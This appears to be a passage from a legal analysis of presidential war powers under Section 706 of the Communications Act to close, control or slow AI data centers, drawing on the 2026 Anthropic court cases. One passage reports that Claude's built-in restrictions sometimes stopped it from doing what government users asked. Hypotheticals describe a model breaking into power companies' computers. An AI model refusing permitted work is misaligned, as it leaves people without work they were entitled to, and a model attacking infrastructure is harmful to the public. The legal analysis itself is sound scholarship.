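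### The priority power in subsection (a)

The argument about slowing data centers in Matthew Conaty's 2025 commentary for CERL depends on congestion, which makes traffic without priority wait.

The President could use subsection (a) to slow an AI data center's traffic, but only to a limited extent. The subsection lets the President give some messages priority and does not mention slowing a particular site. Priority for military traffic delays nobody on a line with spare capacity, so the President would have to classify a great deal of competing traffic as essential to national defense to slow a data center noticeably. The statute leaves that judgment to the President, but the classification would look contrived. Even if it worked, it would make a chatbot answer more slowly but would barely affect a training run confined to one site.

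The President can use this power only during an actual war and, as Opderbeck explains, only after finding that the priority is necessary for national defense and security. It would therefore be unavailable in the AI race or the domestic accident considered earlier, unless the country was also at war.

Subsection (a) also applies only to carriers. Conaty told GBH in April 2025 that in 1934 "carrier" meant telephone companies, especially AT&T's Bell System. He thought the term had since expanded, and pointed to the FCC's net neutrality rules as an attempt to extend it to internet providers. But the Sixth Circuit had rejected that extension three months before the interview. Joyce reads "carriers" as mobile and wireline phone companies, which is closer to current law. A phone company that leases dedicated data lines to the public may still be a carrier for that service. Subsection (a) almost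 certainly doesn't cover a cloud provider's private fiber network, which may carry much of the provider's AI traffic.

### Compensation

Under subsection (e), the President certifies the compensation for "use or control" to Congress, which appropriates the money. An owner who sues for more is paid only 75 percent of the President's figure in the meantime. For a large data center, the suit would go to the Court of Federal Claims in Washington. If the President sets the amount at $100 million and the court later decides that $160 million would be just, the owner receives $75 million at first and another $85 million after winning the case, which could take years.

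The compensation procedure probably does not cover closure. The 1941 House committee wrote that some facilities might have to be "closed, used, or controlled" but promised compensation only for those "used or controlled". A later reform bill, *The Preventing Unwarranted Communications Shutdowns Act*, would have required the government to compensate providers and their customers for any shutdown, according to the summary from Rep. Eshoo's office. The sponsors would have had less reason to include this if existing law already guaranteed that compensation.

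An owner could still sue under the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment, which requires just compensation when the government takes private property for public use, but the closest precedent is unfavorable. In 1942 the War Production Board ordered nonessential gold mines to close, hoping the miners would move to more useful work. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), the Supreme Court held that the government owed the owners nothing because it had not occupied or used the mines. Justice John Marshall Harlan dissented, arguing that the effect on the owners was the same as if the government had taken possession.

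A data center owner would argue that its case differs from that of the gold mines because the Board closed them to save scarce labor and equipment for the war, while an order against an AI model might have no such purpose. Courts today also weigh the owner's financial loss, its reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action. A closure that ruined the company would strengthen its case on financial loss. The government would answer that the closure was temporary and meant to prevent harm, and it would probably have the stronger argument.

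The result changes if the government takes control. In 1943 it seized coal mines to prevent a strike but left the managers in charge. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951) that this was still a taking, and the government had to cover a loss it had caused at one mine. The government would therefore still have to pay for taking over a data center if it left the staff in place. A President who wanted to save money would have a reason to choose closure, even when taking control would harm other customers less.

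Removal falls between the two. If officials carried away the chips, the owner could cite *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), in which the Supreme Court treated a requirement to hand over raisins as a physical taking. If they ordered the owner to disconnect the chips and store them, the order would be more like the one in the gold mine case. If they copied the model's weights, the owner would have a separate claim to raise, because the Court has held that trade secrets can be property under the Takings Clause.

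A developer that rents its chips has a weaker claim to compensation than the building's owner. In 1918 the government requisitioned a steel company's whole output for the year, which left a customer, Omnia, without steel it had contracted to buy below the market price. The Supreme Court ruled in 1923 that the government had taken the steel but not Omnia's contract, so it owed Omnia nothing. Similarly, the cloud provider might be paid for a takeover while the developer whose training run prompted it received nothing. Other customers in the building would have the same problem. A developer with a lease on a particular hall would have a stronger claim, since courts treat a lease as property.

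### Penalties for disobedience

The criminal penalties in subsection (h) also apply to anyone who willfully allows someone else to disobey an order. The subsection ordinarily limits fines to $1,000 for a person and $5,000 for a company, but the general federal fines statute raises those limits to $100,000 and $200,000, or to twice the gain or loss from the crime if that is more. A $200,000 fine is very small compared with the cost of a large training run.

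The possible year in prison is a stronger deterrent than the fine, especially for the engineers and managers who would have to keep the machines running. Anyone who kept training models because they thought the order was unlawful would not normally have the hostile intent that the 20-year maximum requires. The government could also ask a judge for an injunction, and a company that defied it could face daily fines for contempt, to which the $5,000 limit would not apply.

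A cloud provider would probably obey sooner than its tenant, because if it refused, its staff would risk prosecution to protect another company's model. Its main worry would be lawsuits from customers who lost service. Subsection (a) protects carriers from liability when they follow a priority order, but subsection (d) does not protect a company that closes a building. The provider would have to rely on its contracts, which often excuse failures caused by government orders, or on the general rule that a legal prohibition can excuse performance.

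A person accused of disobeying an order could argue that it exceeded the President's authority, since subsection (h) punishes only violations of orders made under Section 706. But if that argument failed, the person could be convicted of a crime, so most companies would find it safer to comply and challenge the order in court.

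## How a court might rule

### Suing over an order from the President

A data center owner that obeyed a closure order and then went to court would normally sue the officials who carried out the order, not the President. In 1867 the Supreme Court refused to stop President Andrew Johnson from enforcing the Reconstruction Acts, and judges have very rarely issued orders against a President's official acts since. When President Truman seized the steel mills in 1952, their owners sued Charles Sawyer, the Secretary of Commerce, and won.

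Plaintiffs can still challenge a presidential order by suing the officials who carry it out. In the Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), Judge Rita Lin considered a social media post in which President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The government objected that a court cannot issue a judgment against the President. Lin replied that the President was not a party to the case and that Anthropic only wanted to stop the agencies from acting on his order. In a data center case, the defendants would be the officials who closed the building and, if the order came through the Office of Science and Technology Policy, that office's Director. A developer that only rents chips in the data center could also sue, and might have to if the data center's owner preferred to comply.

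The owner also needs a type of claim that courts recognize. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) lets judges set aside agency actions that are unlawful or badly reasoned, but the Supreme Court held in 1992 that the President is not an agency. If the Director signed the order, the owner could try an APA claim. The government would reply that the Director was using the President's own power, and lower courts have disagreed about whether the APA covers such actions. A careful President would avoid that dispute by signing the order personally.

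To challenge an order the President has signed, the owner would have to argue that the officials enforcing it have no legal authority at all, which lawyers call an *ultra vires* claim. Anthropic won most of its case before Judge Lin but lost on this claim. She relied on *Dalton v. Specter*, a 1994 case in which the Supreme Court refused to stop the closure of a naval shipyard in Philadelphia. Under *Dalton*, a President who exceeds a statute does not automatically violate the Constitution. The Court said the steel case was different because the government had admitted there that it had no statute to rely on. In a data center case, the government would rely on Section 706.

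*Dalton* still leaves the owner an argument for judicial review. The Court drew on *Dakota Central*, the 1919 telephone case, to distinguish lacking a power from abusing one. The owner would argue that the President lacks any power to close a building that is not a wire facility. Subsection (d) lets the President decide whether a closure is necessary, but not what counts as a facility. A court would probably accept this argument and go on to interpret the statute.

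The type of claim could still affect the result. In 2025 the Supreme Court called an *ultra vires* claim against an agency "essentially a Hail Mary pass", because the challenger must show much more than an ordinary legal mistake. If judges applied that standard to a presidential order, an owner with only a slightly better reading of the statute would lose. The owner would answer that in the 2026 tariff case the Supreme Court simply decided what the statute meant, even though the President himself had ordered the tariffs.

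### The first days

The owner would first ask for a temporary restraining order, which a judge can issue within hours and which usually lasts up to two weeks. It would then seek a preliminary injunction to keep the data center open until the case ends. For either order, the judge considers whether the owner is likely to win, whether it faces harm that a later judgment could not repair, and how its hardship compares with the harm to the government and the public.

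Lost money usually doesn't count as irreparable harm, because the losing party can pay it back. A data center owner has a good argument that its losses would be irreparable, since the government probably owes nothing for a closure. Lin accepted evidence that the government's measures could cost Anthropic several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. Her preliminary injunction had blocked those measures for more than five months when she issued her final ruling in August.

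Another court weighed similar losses differently. Anthropic was also challenging the military's measures under a different statute in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, which refused on April 8 to suspend them while the case went on. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges compared a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with the prospect of judges managing how the military obtains AI "during an active military conflict".

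A data center owner could argue that letting a private building operate does not involve a judge in military purchasing. But the President can use subsection (d) only after proclaiming a state or threat of war, so the government could link almost every case under it to a conflict. On the first night, the government might also show the judge classified evidence that the owner's lawyers could not see. Many judges would then hesitate to order the machines restarted, even if they doubted that the statute covered data centers.

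The steel companies had a similar experience. Truman seized their mills on April 8, 1952, and the next day a judge refused them an emergency order. Another judge ruled for them three weeks later, but higher courts let the government keep the mills until the Supreme Court decided the case on June 2. The D.C. Circuit took far longer to decide Anthropic's case, 200 days, even on an expedited schedule. A developer whose training run stopped for that long could fall a model generation behind.

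A judge could also grant partial relief. The owner could ask for an order that left the building closed but stopped officials from removing chips or wiping drives, since those steps are harder to reverse than a closure. A developer training a model could offer to continue the run with outside lines disconnected and government observers present. That offer would be most persuasive if the government had said it feared an attack over the network.

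Even a full injunction might not last. The government would appeal at once, and in 2025 the Supreme Court granted most of the Trump administration's requests to pause lower-court orders. That year the Court also ruled that an injunction should generally protect only the people who sued, so one owner's victory would not reopen another company's data center.

### How judges weighed security claims against Anthropic

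The Anthropic cases began as a contract dispute. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic refused to allow its use for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On March 3, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two statutes. Challenges under each statute go to a different court, and the two courts disagreed.

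Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27. She acknowledged that judges owe the government deference on national security, but she compared the government's claims with its conduct. Its whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum that officials wrote after announcing most of the measures. On March 17 an under secretary warned that Anthropic might shut off Claude during a military operation, but he dropped the claim in his next statement a week later. The day after the designation became final, he told Anthropic they were "very close" to a new contract. Lin concluded that the government was punishing the company for criticizing it in public.

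On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a security risk. He pointed out that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude that had sometimes stopped it from doing what government users asked, and that a dispute over a military operation had left officials unsure whether it would perform. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a trade group that had backed Anthropic in court, notes that the majority called for "more deference" on national security assessments.

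The majority did not defer on the meaning of the words, however. The statute covers the risk that someone may "sabotage" a product or "otherwise manipulate" it, and the majority concluded from the text that manipulation requires no bad motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she read the same words to require deliberate subversion by deceptive means. The ruling differs from Lin's partly because the two courts applied different statutes. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as having "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in her case.

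Even the judges who sided with the Pentagon interpreted the statute themselves, which is the most useful point for a data center owner. Lin's scrutiny of the government's motives would help less. The procurement laws required Hegseth to make written findings, including that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available. Subsection (d) requires no such finding, and courts probably cannot review the President's judgment that a closure is necessary. Evidence of pretext would mostly support a claim that the President was punishing the owner's speech.

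Neither case is over. The D.C. Circuit's ruling remains in effect, but on October 13 Anthropic asked all the court's judges to rehear the case. Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) said on November 20, while the request was still pending, that they would probably agree. In three major cases since 2018, the court had reversed rulings that sided with the executive. In the California case, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal. A week after Lin's ruling, a Pentagon official insisted that Anthropic was still a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026), and the designation in the D.C. Circuit case was still in effect.

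### The government's case

The government would first argue that the definition of wire communication is broad, noting that the Supreme Court applied it to cable television in 1968. In a 1998 case about disabled prisoners, the Court wrote that a statute's application to situations Congress did not expect "demonstrates breadth" rather than ambiguity. On this view, the definition covers data centers, even though they are new, because they send and receive signals by wire.

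The owner would reply that cable television carried programs to viewers, as the older technology did, while a data center mostly does a different job. It would also cite *Facebook v. Duguid*, a 2021 case about a part of the Communications Act that restricts automatic dialing equipment. One reading of the Act's definition of that equipment would have covered ordinary smartphones, which can store and dial numbers. All nine justices rejected that reading, partly because Congress could hardly have meant to outlaw everyday phone calls. A reading of subsection (d) that covers every bank and hospital is open to the same objection.

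The government would next cite Justice Jackson's opinion in the steel case. Jackson thought that a President acting with Congress's authorization deserves "the widest latitude of judicial interpretation", and that anyone attacking the order bears a heavy burden. Unlike Truman, a President closing a data center would have a statute, and it mentions closing. The government could therefore ask the judge to resolve doubts about the word "facility" in the President's favor.

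Like Thompson's argument about the internet, this assumes that the target is a wire facility. If it isn't, the owner could argue that the order falls in Jackson's weakest category, for presidential acts against the will of Congress. In 1952, several justices stressed that Congress had voted down a proposal five years earlier to let Presidents seize plants in labor disputes. The failed cybersecurity bills of 2009 to 2012 are weaker evidence, because bills fail for many reasons. But the limits in subsection (d) are law, and the owner could argue that a President who ignores them is defying Congress.

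The government's third argument would be that courts should defer to the President on national security, and this would be its most effective argument early in the case. A judge has little basis for rejecting the President's account of what an enemy is doing or how dangerous a model has become. The owner's best response is to accept that account for the sake of argument and reply that a dangerous model does not make the building that houses it a facility for wire communication.

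Finally, the government might claim that the President does not need the statute. According to Executive Functions' *Trump's Struggles With the Networks Over his 'Election Integrity' Speech*, the Justice Department concluded in 1941 that the President had broad war powers over public communications under both the Communications Act and his "other constitutional powers" to protect national security. The article predicts that the department's lawyers would take a similarly sweeping view today.

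The 1941 opinion is weak support for closing a data center. It is the executive branch's advice about its own powers, so it does not bind a judge. It predates the steel case, in which the Supreme Court rejected Truman's claim of constitutional power even though American troops were fighting in Korea. It also predates subsection (d), which the Defense Communications Board requested in December 1941. The Board would have had little reason to request it if the President already had power over wires.

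The constitutional argument would be much stronger during an actual attack. During the Civil War, the Supreme Court accepted that a President must meet an attack with force without waiting for Congress. If an enemy was steering missiles from servers in Virginia, few judges would order the government to leave the servers running while the court decided whether they were a "facility" under Section 706. The argument gets weaker as the danger becomes less immediate, and it barely applies to a model that might become dangerous after more training.

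### What the words meant in 1942

On the merits, the owner would start by arguing that a statute's words keep the meaning they had when Congress enacted them, a rule most judges now accept. The government could accept this rule too, because a fixed meaning can still cover new things. The two sides would disagree about which new things it covers.

In *Wisconsin Central v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held, five to four, that a 1937 tax on railroad workers' "money remuneration" did not apply to stock options. The Court reasoned that people in 1937 understood money as a medium of exchange, and stock is not ordinarily used to buy things. But it had no doubt that the tax would cover an electronic paycheck, even if such payments were not common in 1937. A data center's fiber is like the electronic paycheck, because it is a newer means of doing what a telegraph wire did. The data center's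 owner would argue that the AI chips are more like the stock options, because they are valuable and closely connected to what Congress named but are not the same thing.

In a 1940 demonstration, George Stibitz operated a distant calculator by teletype. A well-informed reader in January 1942 would surely have called the line and the teletypes facilities for wire communication, but would probably have called the calculator a calculator, even though it received and sent messages over the line. An AI model that answers questions over a network is much closer to Stibitz's calculator than to his teletype.

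The government would respond that the definition includes apparatus for "receipt" and "delivery" of communications, and that the calculator had to receive each problem and deliver each answer. This argument is fair for the part of the machine that handled messages but less convincing for the part that did the arithmetic, especially after the D.C. Circuit's 2005 decision on television receivers.

The owner could add that disobeying an order under Section 706 is a crime, and that judges traditionally resolve serious doubts about criminal statutes in the defendant's favor. In 1931 the Supreme Court refused to apply a law on stolen motor vehicles to an airplane, although the law covered any "self-propelled vehicle" not designed for rails. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes reasoned that the words made ordinary people think of vehicles on land. The government would answer that a company facing a specific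 order has had fair warning because it knows what it must do.

### What *Loper Bright* changes

For 40 years, judges had to accept a federal agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute that it administered. The Supreme Court ended that rule in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* in June 2024, and judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. If the FCC or the White House announced during a crisis that data centers are wire facilities, a court could consider the reasoning but would not have to accept it.

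The government would gain little by pointing out that *Loper Bright* interprets the APA, which does not apply to the President. The *Chevron* deference it ended was for agencies, and the justices also relied on the older principle that judges decide what the law means.

Two other parts of the decision help the government somewhat. The justices said the executive's reading of a statute deserves particular respect when it dates from about the time of enactment and has stayed the same since. Roosevelt's order of March 1942 meets the first condition, and it treated the wire power as covering inspection and parts of facilities. But Roosevelt took his definition of wire communication from the Act, so his order does not support a wider one. The justices also left earlier rulings in place even where judges had deferred to an agency. The D.C. Circuit's 1982 decision on computer services therefore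 still stands for the FCC rules it approved, although a judge today would not have to extend it to AI.

*Loper Bright* removes the deference the government's reading of the statute would once have received, but it is not by itself a reason for the owner to win. The loss of deference matters most where the two sides' readings are closest in strength, as they are for inference.

### The tariff ruling and the major questions doctrine

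The closest recent test of an old emergency statute was over the tariffs President Trump put on goods from nearly every country in 2025. He imposed them under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets a President who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, decided on February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 that the Act authorizes no tariffs. By then the government had collected more than $200 billion, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026).

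All six justices in the majority agreed on an ordinary reading of the text. The Act lists nine things a President may do to imports, from investigating them to prohibiting them, and none is a tax. "Regulate" does not normally mean "tax." When Congress gives Presidents power over tariffs, it uses words like "duty" and sets limits.

Three of the six, Chief Justice John Roberts and Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett, also relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires the executive to have clear authorization from Congress before it uses a power of vast economic or political significance. Roberts cited earlier cases that applied similar reasoning to student loan forgiveness, a nationwide shift away from coal and a vaccine mandate for 84 million people. He thought it significant that no President had used the 1977 Act for tariffs in almost 50 years. The other three, Justices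 Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, thought the doctrine was unnecessary because an ordinary reading of the Act was enough.

A data center owner could make a similar argument. No President has publicly used Section 706 against a computer facility in nearly 85 years. A reading that covers AI data centers would also give Presidents power over most of the country's computers, which is at least as important as student loans. And members of Congress have named computers explicitly when they wanted a bill to cover them. Opderbeck's *Cybersecurity and Executive Power* quotes a 2009 bill that would have let the President shut down traffic to a "critical infrastructure information system or network", and subsection (d) contains no similar phrase.

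The government has an answer to each of these points. The long disuse means less than it did for tariffs, because Presidents have declared dozens of emergencies under the 1977 Act but have rarely proclaimed a state or threat of war. The 2009 bill never became law, whereas Roberts compared the 1977 Act with tariff laws that Congress had passed. The government would also say that closing one building is not a major question. This is partly right, but a large AI campus can cost tens of billions of dollars, and Roberts counted a case with nearly $50 billion at stake as major. The owner would add that courts applying the doctrine consider how much power the President is claiming, and that a judge cannot approve this closure without approving the reading of Section 706 it relies on.

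The government can best distinguish the tariff case by pointing to the text. The statute in that case never mentioned tariffs, while subsection (d) expressly allows the President to close facilities. Congress clearly granted a drastic power, and the only doubt is which facilities it covers. A judge may see that as an ordinary question of definition that doesn't require the major questions doctrine. But the Court has applied the doctrine to such questions too. In 2000, before it had settled on the name, it held that tobacco was too important an industry for Congress to have placed under the Food and Drug Administration through general words about drugs and devices.

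Ball and Frazier wrote in May 2026 that basing a federal review system for AI models on the Communications Act would require a "stretched" interpretation, which courts would likely not condone. They did not consider closing a data center, and their view only partly supports an owner challenging a closure. A President who ordered a review would have to show that the Act grants a power to review and that this power covers AI models. The Act already grants a power to close, so a President who closed a data center would only have to show that this power covers data centers. Executive Functions argued that the doctrine would strengthen a challenge if a President used the radio power in subsection (c) against broadcasters. A data center's owner would have a better textual argument than broadcasters, because broadcasters clearly have stations.

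### Whether the doctrine is weaker in wartime

In the tariff case, the government argued that the doctrine should not apply to emergency laws. Roberts rejected this, quoting Jackson's warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". He also rejected the government's proposed exception for foreign affairs, but on narrower grounds. The Constitution gives Congress alone the power to tax, and the government had admitted that the President has no tariff power of his own in peacetime. Roberts left open whether the exception might cover "other powers that implicate foreign affairs".

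A court is most likely to make an exception for war. The President is commander in chief and shares responsibility for national defense with Congress, so a court has less reason to assume that Congress would grant war powers only in precise terms. The government did not defend the tariffs as a use of war powers, and Roberts remarked that the country was not at war with every nation in the world. A lawyer defending a closure under subsection (d) would point to the statute's heading, "War powers of President".

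Only three justices applied the doctrine to the tariffs. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, would have made an exception for foreign affairs, and would presumably make one for war. Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson did not use the doctrine. If the same nine justices heard a data center case, the owner could count on at most three votes for this argument and would need votes from Kagan's group to win. The owner should therefore argue first from the ordinary meaning of the text and use the doctrine as support.

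The Regulatory Review likewise concluded that the doctrine "appears more tenuous" since the tariff case. Commentary on the law blog Notice & Comment is more encouraging for owners, because judges can become more skeptical of emergency powers without using the doctrine. It describes the ruling as the starkest example yet of a shift in how courts treat emergency statutes, after they had mostly sided with the executive for a long time.

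The scope of any wartime exception to the major questions doctrine would probably depend on the facts. If the President closed a data center because an enemy was using it in a shooting war, the doctrine would have very little force. If the President proclaimed a threat of war over an AI race and then closed an American company's training site, the order would look much more like domestic economic regulation. Truman's seizure of the steel mills also tried to control American industry during a foreign war, and the Court stopped it long before it had a major questions doctrine.

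### Closing a service that people speak through

An owner could also challenge a closure under the First Amendment. People use chatbots to ask questions, write and learn, so closing an inference service cuts them off from speaking and receiving information. The owner would call the closure a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it happens, which courts almost never allow. In 1971, during the Vietnam War, the Supreme Court refused to let the government stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the war.

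The government has a good precedent in *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986). New York officials wanted to close an adult bookstore because its customers used the building for prostitution. The Supreme Court held that the closure raised no First Amendment problem, since the law was aimed at prostitution and had nothing to do with books. If the President closed a data center because a model there was breaking into power companies' computers, the closure would likewise be aimed at conduct. The case would be quite different if the President objected to what the model told its users, such as how to build a weapon or whom to vote for.

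The government also won on national security grounds in the TikTok case. In January 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that would ban the video app, used by some 170 million Americans, unless its Chinese parent company sold it. The justices assumed that the law burdened speech but accepted the government's concern about China collecting users' data. A data center owner could answer that Congress studied TikTok and passed a law about it, but has made no such judgment about AI data centers.

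Courts also haven't settled whether a model's answers are speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was protected speech. The owner would have a stronger argument based on the users' own questions and their interest in reading the answers.

A claim of retaliation could be stronger than any of these. Lin ruled for Anthropic largely because Trump and Hegseth had attacked its views in the same posts that announced the measures. The D.C. Circuit rejected the claim because it thought the Pentagon had acted over a contract term. An owner whose chief executive had criticized the President a week before the closure would have a serious case, whatever the building was used for. But this claim depends on officials putting their motives in writing, which a disciplined administration would avoid doing.

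The owner might also object that it had no hearing. Lin held that the government should have heard Anthropic before acting, while the D.C. Circuit held that prompt notice from the Pentagon and a chance to respond afterward were enough. Subsection (d) provides for neither procedure. In a real emergency, a court would probably let the closure take effect and require a hearing soon after.

### The owner's arguments, ranked

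The ranking below is an inference from these cases, assuming that the President has issued a valid proclamation and that officials have not revealed a retaliatory motive. *Loper Bright* has no row because it only supports the argument from the text.

| Owner's argument | Training | Inference | Cloud hosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| The building is not a facility for wire communication | First, strong | First, moderate | Second, fairly weak |
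| The major questions doctrine requires clearer words | Second, moderate | Second, moderate | Third, weak |
| Closing the building burdens speech | Third, very weak | Third, fairly weak | First, moderate |

The owner of a training run has the strongest argument from the statute's text and the weakest from free speech, because nobody outside the company is using the model yet. The owner could argue that writing software is expression, which some courts have accepted for computer code, but an order to switch off chips does not target anything the code expresses.

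A cloud data center that handles email and calls for millions of people may well be a wire facility, and the more clearly the text covers it, the less the major questions doctrine can help the provider. But closing the building would silence thousands of websites and businesses that have nothing to do with the AI model. Even under the fairly lenient test in the TikTok case, the government may not burden much more speech than it needs to. A judge could use that test to push the government toward a narrower order, such as disconnecting the one customer it is worried about, which may be the best result a cloud provider can expect in wartime.

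The owner of an inference service has no argument as strong as the best one available to the owner of a training operation. The inference owner would probably win narrowly if the case moved at a peacetime pace, but could easily lose if a court decided it quickly during a war.

A court could also treat parts of a data center differently, letting the President close the routers, switches and outside fiber but ordering officials to leave the computing halls alone. That ruling would give almost complete protection to a company running a training job with its data on site. It would give almost none to a chatbot operator, because users reach the chatbot through the network equipment that the President could close.
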